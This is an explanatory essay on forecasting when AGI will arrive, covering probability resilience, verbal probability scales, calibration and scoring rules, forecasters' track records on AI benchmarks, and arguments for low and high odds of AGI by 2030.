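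You can't infer the probability someone gives to AGI by 2030 from the width of their distribution alone. Somebody who is certain that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2045 has a very narrow distribution and gives no chance of AGI by 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution spans decades, but he gives about even odds by 2030.

The last sense is resilience, which is how little a credence would move in response to new evidence or arguments. It is the hardest for others to detect, because two people can state the same probability and distribution but differ in resilience.

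### A coin toss and a guess

A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Suppose somebody also gives AGI by 2030 a 50 per cent chance, because she finds the arguments on both sides equally good. A ticket that pays £100 if the coin lands heads is worth £50 to her, and so is a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by 2030. The two probabilities differ only in how far they would move if she learned more.

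Say that her credence in AGI is an average over two hypotheses that she considers equally likely. If current methods are nearly enough, she thinks AGI by 2030 has a 90 per cent chance. If they are not, she thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. She then reads about an experimental result that is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Her odds on the first hypothesis rise from 1 to 3, so its probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Her credence in AGI by 2030 becomes

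0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%.

A result that favoured the second hypothesis by the same factor would have lowered her credence to 30 per cent. Before she reads the result, the two results are equally likely, and the average of 70 and 30 is the 50 per cent she started with. Her credence could move a long way, but she has no reason to expect it to move up rather than down.

If she knew the coin was fair, she could watch ten heads in a row and still give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next toss. But with a fast enough camera, she might be able to predict how the coin will land while it is still in the air, and her credence would change. How resilient a credence is therefore depends on what evidence a person might get, and she can expect to get a good deal of evidence about AGI before 2030.

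The difference affects how much she should pay to wait, but not a bet she has to make at once. Suppose each ticket costs £60. At 50 per cent she should buy neither. Watching earlier tosses of the coin is worth nothing to her, but reading the experimental result before deciding is worth £5, because there is a one-in-two chance that she will reach 70 per cent and buy the AGI ticket at an expected profit of £10.

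At the start of the dialogue, Demski wrote that over the past few years his views had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen or a researcher named Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. He entered the dialogue partly to find out whether he could defend his current view or would change it again, and by the end he had lowered his probability from 60 per cent to 30. His 60 per cent was therefore not confident in either sense, since it was neither near 1 nor resilient. It may still have been higher than the evidence allowed, as Benson-Tilsen believed.

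Some people try to express resilience by putting a second probability on the first. One forum writer put the chance of near-term AGI at significantly less than 0.1 per cent, and added that he was more than 95 per cent confident of this. These two numbers constrain each other. Suppose he gives a 5 per cent chance to being wrong about the evidence, and that if he is wrong, the evidence actually supports a 10 per cent chance of AGI. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5 per cent, to his overall credence, which is five times the limit he set. To stay below 0.1 per cent, he has to think that even if he is wrong about the evidence, it supports a chance of less than 2 per cent on average.

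A very low credence therefore needs to be more resilient than a middling one. If someone's estimate is 50 per cent, serious doubts about her reasoning can push it in both directions and may cancel out. An estimate of 0.1 per cent can barely fall, so nearly any serious doubt raises it.

### How "short" became shorter

The meaning of "short timelines" has changed within a decade. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), an essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. She prefers the term "human-level AI" because she thinks experts use "AGI" in too many different ways.

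Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence it would come within, say, the next 30 years. One post from 2016 took 8,500 words to justify a probability of more than 10 per cent that such AI would arrive by 2036. In practice, people with short timelines wanted to start preparing at once, since preparations could take decades, while people with long timelines considered this a waste of effort.

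By 2025, short timelines meant forecasts like Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030. Ord's example of long timelines is Erdil, whose median was then 20 years away. Before ChatGPT, 20 years had counted as short. A graph by 80,000 Hours, which Ord reproduces, shows the average Metaculus forecast falling from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period.

The probability associated with short timelines has risen too. In 2016, someone who gave a chance of just over 10 per cent within 20 years counted as an advocate of short timelines. In 2025, Wyeth took high confidence in short timelines to mean at least a 75 per cent chance within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who give roughly 20 per cent by 2039, now seem to have long timelines, but they would easily have met the 2016 standard. By that standard, most people on both sides of the present debate should agree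 that preparation is worthwhile, and they disagree mainly about how urgent it is.

This change took place among people who follow AI closely. One reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only in the tech circles she knew. He wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes".

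Two forum writers had argued about these labels years earlier. The most thorough forecast available at the time had a median about 35 years away, and one writer complained that calling 20 years or more "long" made a radical position look like the consensus. The other replied that calling ten years "short" did the same thing in reverse, because each word implies that some other date is normal. He thought reasonable medians ranged from about 2 to 40 years. He offered to drop both words and use numbers, and the first writer agreed. The idea didn't catch on much, and the title of Benson-Tilsen and Demski's dialogue still uses one of the labels.

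Giving numbers would also have exposed an ambiguity, since "short timelines" doesn't name an event. Another forum writer noticed that some investors use it to mean that AI companies will multiply their revenue a hundredfold within five years. People who worry about AI may use it to mean that these companies will be able to impose a worldwide dictatorship in that time. An investor and a safety researcher could therefore agree that timelines are short while forecasting different events.

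### Words with official numbers

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem long before AI forecasters did. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. A State Department official asked what odds this meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

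Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed numerical ranges. The American intelligence agencies now have a scale of this kind in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own. The three scales describe the same five credences as follows.

| Credence | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
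| 1% | No phrase; the lowest range starts at 2% | Almost no chance (1–5%) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| 10% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| 30% | Probably not (20–40%) | Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| 60% | Chances about even (40–60%) | Likely (55–80%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 90% | Almost certain (87–99%) | Very likely (80–95%) | Very likely (90–100%) |

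The scales agree reasonably well except at 60 per cent, which was Demski's starting point. An American intelligence analyst would have to call AGI by 2030 "likely" at that probability, while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Amodei's "almost certainly" would mean at least 87 per cent on Kent's scale and at least 95 per cent on the agencies' scale.

The IPCC's ranges overlap, because "likely" covers 66 to 100 per cent and so includes "very likely". This suits forecasters who can defend a lower limit but no upper one, such as someone willing to say that AGI by 2050 has at least a 66 per cent chance, but not that the chance is below 90 per cent. The agencies' ranges meet only at their ends, so an analyst who chooses "likely" also denies that the event is "very likely".

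The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale from likelihood. The scale runs from very low to very high, according to the quality and amount of the evidence and how far experts agree. In the IPCC's 2007 report, "high confidence" still meant about an 8-in-10 chance of being correct, which is close to Wyeth's first definition. The IPCC's 2010 guidance dropped the numbers and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. ICD 203 also separates confidence from likelihood, and it forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence, so that readers don't mix them up.

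Under such a system, one person could put AGI by 2030 at 30 per cent and another at 1 per cent, both with low confidence. Confidence of this kind isn't quite the same as resilience, because people can be stubborn about a credence that has little evidence behind it. But in a field where experts disagree, such a credence ought to move easily when better evidence arrives.

An official scale helps only if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing phrases from ICD 203 and gave the probabilities they thought the phrases expressed. One group saw only the phrases. A second could click to open a table of the official ranges, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw it in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". With no guidance, answers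 matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time on average. The brackets raised this to 66 per cent and were the only format that made a substantial difference.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's phrases on members of the public in 24 countries and found that people consistently took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. If readers interpret AGI forecasts in the same way, they will take "very unlikely by 2030" to mean a higher probability than the forecaster intended and "almost certain by 2030" to mean a lower one, so the two camps will seem closer together than they are.

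### Event, date, probability, resilience

To avoid these confusions, a forecast should define the event specifically enough to exclude near misses. Benson-Tilsen's definition in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* requires AI to affect the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to make powerful artefacts. A narrow program that discovered how to build objects atom by atom could also transform the world, but he wouldn't count it as AGI. The forecast should also give a calendar date, because "within ten years" refers to a later deadline each time someone repeats it. It should state the probability as a number, with any verbal description beside it.

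To show how resilient a probability is, a forecaster can say how much a particular kind of evidence would change it. Demski's position at the end of the dialogue might read: "I give strongly superhuman AI a 30 per cent chance by 31 December 2030. A few weeks of argument have just halved this number, and a few more could change it as much again." Wyeth said in 2025 that he would go to 75 per cent or more if AI showed competent agentic behaviour, meaning that it could pursue goals over many steps without going badly wrong. When asked to be more specific, he accepted success on realistic software tasks that take people more than 8 to 16 hours.

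Most audiences will want a shorter summary. Ord has suggested telling the general public that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This sentence conveys how wide the distribution is, although "can't rule out" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance. One of his readers proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another reader thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends.

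Stating what would change a forecast also lets other people check it. Suppose somebody gives AGI by 2030 a 30 per cent chance. She says she would raise that to 75 per cent if there are competent agents by the end of 2027, and lower it to 20 per cent if there aren't. Her current estimate has to be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If q is her probability of competent agents by then, 75q + 20(1 − q) = 30, so q is about 18 per cent. If she thinks such agents are more likely than not, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

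## How can a forecast of a single event be well or badly calibrated?

A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other can still be far too optimistic or pessimistic about AGI. The usual test is to compare her probabilities with what happens. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) defines calibration as the match between predictions and the observed frequencies of events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 60 per cent chance, about 60 should happen.

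AGI will either arrive by the end of 2030 or not, so the observed frequency will be 100 per cent or 0 per cent. Neither matches Demski's original 60 per cent or Benson-Tilsen's 1 per cent. A single forecast therefore can't be well or badly calibrated, and only a person or method with a long list of forecasts can be.

The list of forecasts has to be long. If 100 independent events each have a 60 per cent chance, between 50 and 70 of them will usually happen. A hundred forecasts are therefore barely enough to tell whether someone who says 60 per cent should be saying 70. Low probabilities are even harder to check. Someone who gives each of 100 such events a 1 per cent chance looks well calibrated if none of them happens, but that result has a 37 per cent chance if 1 per cent is right and still a 13 per cent chance if she should have said 2 per cent. Nobody has a hundred cases comparable to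 AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Calibration, accuracy and good reasons

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning. Another looks at the clouds and says 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest, and it rains on 90 per cent of the days when she says 90 and 10 per cent of the days when she says 10. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps you decide when to take an umbrella. Her forecasts are also more accurate, meaning that they are usually closer to what happens.

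A forecast can also be accurate by luck. Suppose that before a roll of a fair die, one person gives a six a one-in-six chance, and another gives it 90 per cent because he dreamt of a six. If a six comes up, the dreamer's forecast was more accurate, but the first person's was more reasonable given what they both knew. A thousand rolls would show that the dreamer forecasts badly, but the question of AGI by 2030 will be resolved only once. Benson-Tilsen complained that the evidence available in 2025 didn't support a number like Demski's. If AGI arrived in 2029, that would be some evidence against the complaint, but it wouldn't refute it.

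### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Scoring rules grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)².

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses as a baseline for the forecasts of three AI models. All three did substantially better. The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is measured in bits. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule to award its reputation points.

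| Credence in AGI by 2030 | Brier penalty if it arrives | Brier penalty if it doesn't | Logarithmic penalty if it arrives | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 9.97 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If she reports 60 per cent, her expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. It rises to 0.40 if she exaggerates and reports 100 per cent, and to 0.25 if she hedges and reports 50 per cent.

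The Brier and logarithmic rules treat very small probabilities differently. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so if AGI arrives by 2030, somebody who said 0.1 per cent does hardly worse than somebody who said 1 per cent. On the logarithmic rule the difference is 3.3 bits, and somebody who said zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for arguments between people who think AGI by 2030 is very unlikely and people who think it is practically impossible.

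If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the forecaster who said 60 per cent gets a Brier penalty of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got for saying 50 per cent. This alone doesn't show that she made a mistake.

### What the outcome would show about the two forecasters

We can treat the two credences as rival hypotheses and compare the probabilities they gave to the outcome. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the optimist had given that 60 per cent and the sceptic 1 per cent, so the outcome favours the optimist by 60 to 1, or 5.9 bits. If it doesn't, the sceptic had given that 99 per cent and the optimist 40 per cent, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only about 2.5 to 1, or 1.3 bits.

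Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should be about 98 per cent sure of the 60 per cent forecaster's view if AGI arrives, but only about 71 per cent sure of the sceptic's if it doesn't. With Demski's revised credence of 30 per cent, arrival would favour his view over the sceptic's by 30 to 1, and non-arrival would favour the sceptic's by 1.4 to 1. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, that would be very weak evidence that Demski's credence at the end of the dialogue was too high.

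The onlooker's prior belief matters too. If she had studied the arguments and thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the 60 per cent forecaster was the better guide, AGI's arrival would raise that to 38 per cent. She could still reasonably think he had probably been lucky.

A yes-or-no question about 2030 also gives the same score to very different outcomes. AI progress stopping in 2027 would count the same as AGI arriving in March 2031, though the first would be much worse for Demski's original view. It would take about five non-arrivals, on independent questions with the same pair of probabilities, to favour the sceptic as strongly as one arrival would favour his opponent. This is a reason to look at other questions the same people have answered.

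### The danger of counting early

Such a tally can mislead before the deadlines have passed. A question like "will this happen by 2030?" can close early if the answer is yes, but must stay open until the deadline if the answer is no. Suppose there are 100 of these questions, each with a 30 per cent chance of a yes, spread evenly over the period. Halfway through, about 15 will have closed with a yes and none with a no. A forecaster who correctly gave 30 per cent to all of them would seem to have set the probabilities far too low.

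*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect with 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from Metaculus. Only 35 of these events, or 1.7 per cent, had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve.

AI forecasts are especially prone to this. A forecast that some test score will reach 40 per cent by the end of the year is proved too low as soon as a model scores 60, whereas a forecast of 80 per cent can't be proved too high until the year is over. Before the deadlines, then, most known errors will be underestimates.

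### What forecasters expected of AI

Groups of forecasters are generally well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts across four platforms and twelve domains, and found that the market probabilities were highly calibrated. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket also depends on the subject and on how far away the outcome is. Prices on political questions, for example, are often too close to 50 per cent. A good record on elections or next month's inflation may therefore tell us little about forecasts of AI five years ahead.

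The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a more relevant record, from the tournament that included the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned what AI could do, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

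| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

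Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the product would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The arrival of AGI would favour a 60 per cent forecast over a 1 per cent forecast by slightly less, 60 to 1. But the questions are closely related. Language models improved faster after 2022 than nearly anyone expected, and this one surprise probably explains most of the four results. If we count them as a single observation, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1.

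The superforecasters did better than the experts on other questions, so over all 38 they were about as accurate as the experts forecasting in their own fields. The experts had been even more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps the experts did well on AI partly because they expect rapid progress in general, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

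Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned either unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The tournament can't settle whether a sceptic about AGI by 2030 is right to use those questions as the comparison or a believer is right to use the four AI questions.

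The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found similar errors three years later. In a survey of its expert panel that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so the advance was smaller than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three different ones.

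People who follow AI more closely have made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
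| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

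The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24 per cent when the previous best was 2 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement, a year ahead of the deadline. Even this group's revenue forecast was off by a factor of almost two.

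### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He ranked superforecasters and the general public as the most over-cautious, with AI experts somewhat better. In his view, company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

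Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also scored his own forecasts. As a member of FRI's panel, he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete six-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, which seemed on track. Most of the panel had expected three hours, which AI reached in April. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated intervals, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he had forecast. Five questions are too few to show whether his intervals were the right width. If they were 80 per cent intervals, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have about a one-in-four chance of missing at least twice.

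Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and his forecasts assumed a rate about halfway between the new one and the old one. The new rate continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test could be as large as a rise from 10 to 20, because both double the score.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that FRI's median expert in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would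 do this by the end of 2027, so if the proof holds up, his Brier penalty will be 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a similar prediction in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd made his tally before the end of 2026, so it is subject to the bias from counting early. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high, but it couldn't yet count as a miss. The scores AI has already reached will still stand at the deadline, though, so the main finding is unlikely to be reversed.

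### Company leaders and AI 2027

Other scorekeepers judge the industry much more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as failures. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth failure was the researcher Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists has since grown. The one success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often company leaders are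 wrong.

Todd calls the same people only slightly too optimistic because he measures how late they were. Judged against a fixed deadline, a prediction that came true a year late would simply count as wrong. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. Amodei's claim about code fits this fairly well, at least for his own company, which had passed 90 per cent by November 2026.

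We can't tell from the rule whether AGI will come by 2030. In February 2025 Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" might arrive by 2026 or 2027. If the wait from that month is one to three times as long as he suggested, the "country" would arrive between 2026 and late 2033. Applying the rule to AGI is also doubtful, because the rule comes from predictions about much smaller steps.

*AI 2027* can be graded in more detail because it described what AI would do month by month. Todd reports an assessment by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would come three to ten months late. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026,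 when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. It described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a modest delay is roughly what they expected.

However, this grade depends on the choice of measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than test tasks. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied.

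### From these records to a date for AGI

Forecasters who kept underestimating AI's test scores, even after earlier surprises, were probably updating too slowly. If their forecast dates for AGI rest on the same expectations, those dates should move earlier. This is a good argument against a forecaster who said in 2022 that AGI was far off because AI would need decades to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics.

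It is much weaker against people who never thought test scores were a good guide to AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. An important difference between them is how much they think progress on tests reveals about progress towards AGI, so they could agree on next year's scores and still be many years apart on AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 did make bolder forecasts about tests than the other respondents. But the two groups were about equally accurate, with those who gave later dates doing slightly better.

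In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania separates the claim that AI will improve very fast from the claim that it will transform the world. He thinks the industry has been right about the speed of improvement, which makes the lack of visible growth or job losses more puzzling. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone who defines AGI by its effects on the world could count this as evidence for the sceptics, although forecasters with short timelines mostly expect such effects to come late and suddenly.

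A forecaster can be right about the steps to AGI but wrong about the date. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need and when companies would be able to afford it, and her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and says that most of her assumptions held up, but judges her date about twenty years too late. That judgment is provisional because AGI by her definition hasn't arrived, so the comparison is with what other forecasters now believe. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, which is a reason to take her views seriously, but despite her skill at one-year forecasts, she had moved her own AGI date by a decade or more.

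FRI compared the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on resolved short-run questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The long-run questions were about risk rather than the date of AGI, but the results don't support the idea that the best short-run forecasters share a view of the distant future.

A reader who in 2022 gave equal trust to the superforecasters' 1 per cent for AGI by 2030 and the AI specialists' 9 per cent would have started at 5 per cent. Adjusting her trust in each group to fit its record on the four AI questions can raise this to about 9 per cent at most. She gets there if she treats the questions as independent and fully relevant to AGI, because she then trusts the specialists almost completely. If she treats them as one observation that favours the specialists by 3 to 1, she gets 7 per cent, and if she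 thinks they are irrelevant to AGI, she stays at 5. To go above 9 per cent, she has to argue that both groups underestimated progress towards AGI as well as progress on tests, which requires a view about how the two are connected.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. FRI hopes to use the results to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run, but the question about AGI will also have closed by then.

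## What evidence would justify 1 per cent, and what 60 per cent?

Benson-Tilsen and Demski spent most of their dialogue on how far progress on tests is progress towards AGI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set out the case for a low number as a short chain of premises:

- General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
- A computer doesn't implement those ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge.
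- There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
- We should therefore be fairly uninformed about when AGI will come, though current systems give some reason to expect it sooner.
- An uninformed person spreads her probability over many decades, which leaves little for the next five years.

He means fundamental ideas. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives examples such as universal computation, probability distributions and gradient descent, the method used to adjust a neural network to reduce its errors.

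Demski agreed that AGI needs more ideas but expected them to be much easier to find. He accepted the comparison with steel, but pointed out that bridges become far more likely once people are trying to build them. Before anyone had built a bridge, the same argument would have shown that bridges were a long way off. He disagreed mainly about the evidence. He can talk to his computer much as he would to a person, which would normally be a strong sign that many of the necessary ideas are in place.

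Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas are hard because evolution found them through an enormous search with feedback from whole lifetimes. Natural selection could favour a genetic change even if it improved thinking only over 20 years. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks with clear scores, so we should expect their systems to be very good at those tasks and much worse at everything else. Demski also agreed with this.

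Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4 per cent chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030, and said the chance was obviously above 0.1 per cent. In an earlier post he gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance over the next 10 to 15 years, partly to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning, and put his median around 2075. At a constant yearly rate, that implies a 1 to 6 per cent chance over five and a half years, and his 1 per cent for 2030 is at the bottom of that range.

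### The missing update

When a person talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that she would recognise its structures in a new setting and could modify them. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer the same of language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well represented in the training data. In his view, people rightly concluded from the models' fluency that the models were surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that fluency takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update.

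A likelihood ratio shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster thought fluent chatbots had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by 2025 if AGI was coming by 2030, and a 5 per cent chance if it wasn't. Their arrival would multiply her odds on AGI by 18, or about four bits. She then notices that the chatbots lack other abilities she had expected to come with fluency, and realises that copying patterns from a vast amount of human text can produce fluent conversation without AGI. If she had thought of this in 2016, she would have given fluent chatbots a 50 per cent chance even without AGI. The ratio would then be 1.8, or less than one bit.

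Demski accepted part of this, since he had expected this level of conversation to come with much more understanding. But he also considered a simpler explanation, that the first version of any technology is incomplete. Early aeroplanes lacked many things people had imagined, and this didn't show flight was easier than it looked. He also worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do. Someone who lowers her opinion of every task as soon as AI can do it will never see evidence for AGI. She needs to say in advance which abilities would count, and Benson-Tilsen did name some.

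### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reach a very low number another way in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They list ten steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
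| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A huge expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

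None of these probabilities looks extreme, but the ten steps would have to average about 79 per cent each to reach even 10 per cent overall. Critics objected that the steps are correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 95 per cent chance of success at each of ten steps, or hard, with a 25 per cent chance at each. Every step then has a 60 per cent chance on average, and multiplying those ten averages gives 0.6 per cent. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 30 per cent, because all ten will often succeed in an easy world.

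Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say their probabilities already take the earlier successes into account, and that they assume, for example, much faster construction of chip factories in a world close to AGI. If so, the multiplication is valid, but such probabilities are hard to estimate well. In the example, nine successes would be overwhelming evidence of an easy world, so the tenth step should get almost 95 per cent. Someone who still put 60 per cent on every step would get an answer 50 times too low.

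AI might also bypass some of the steps. An AGI that costs far too much to replace a shop assistant could still be worth running to design cheaper chips. If it were good at research, it could help work out how AI should learn everything else. Failing at a step would then cause a delay or require another route, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps treats every failure as final.

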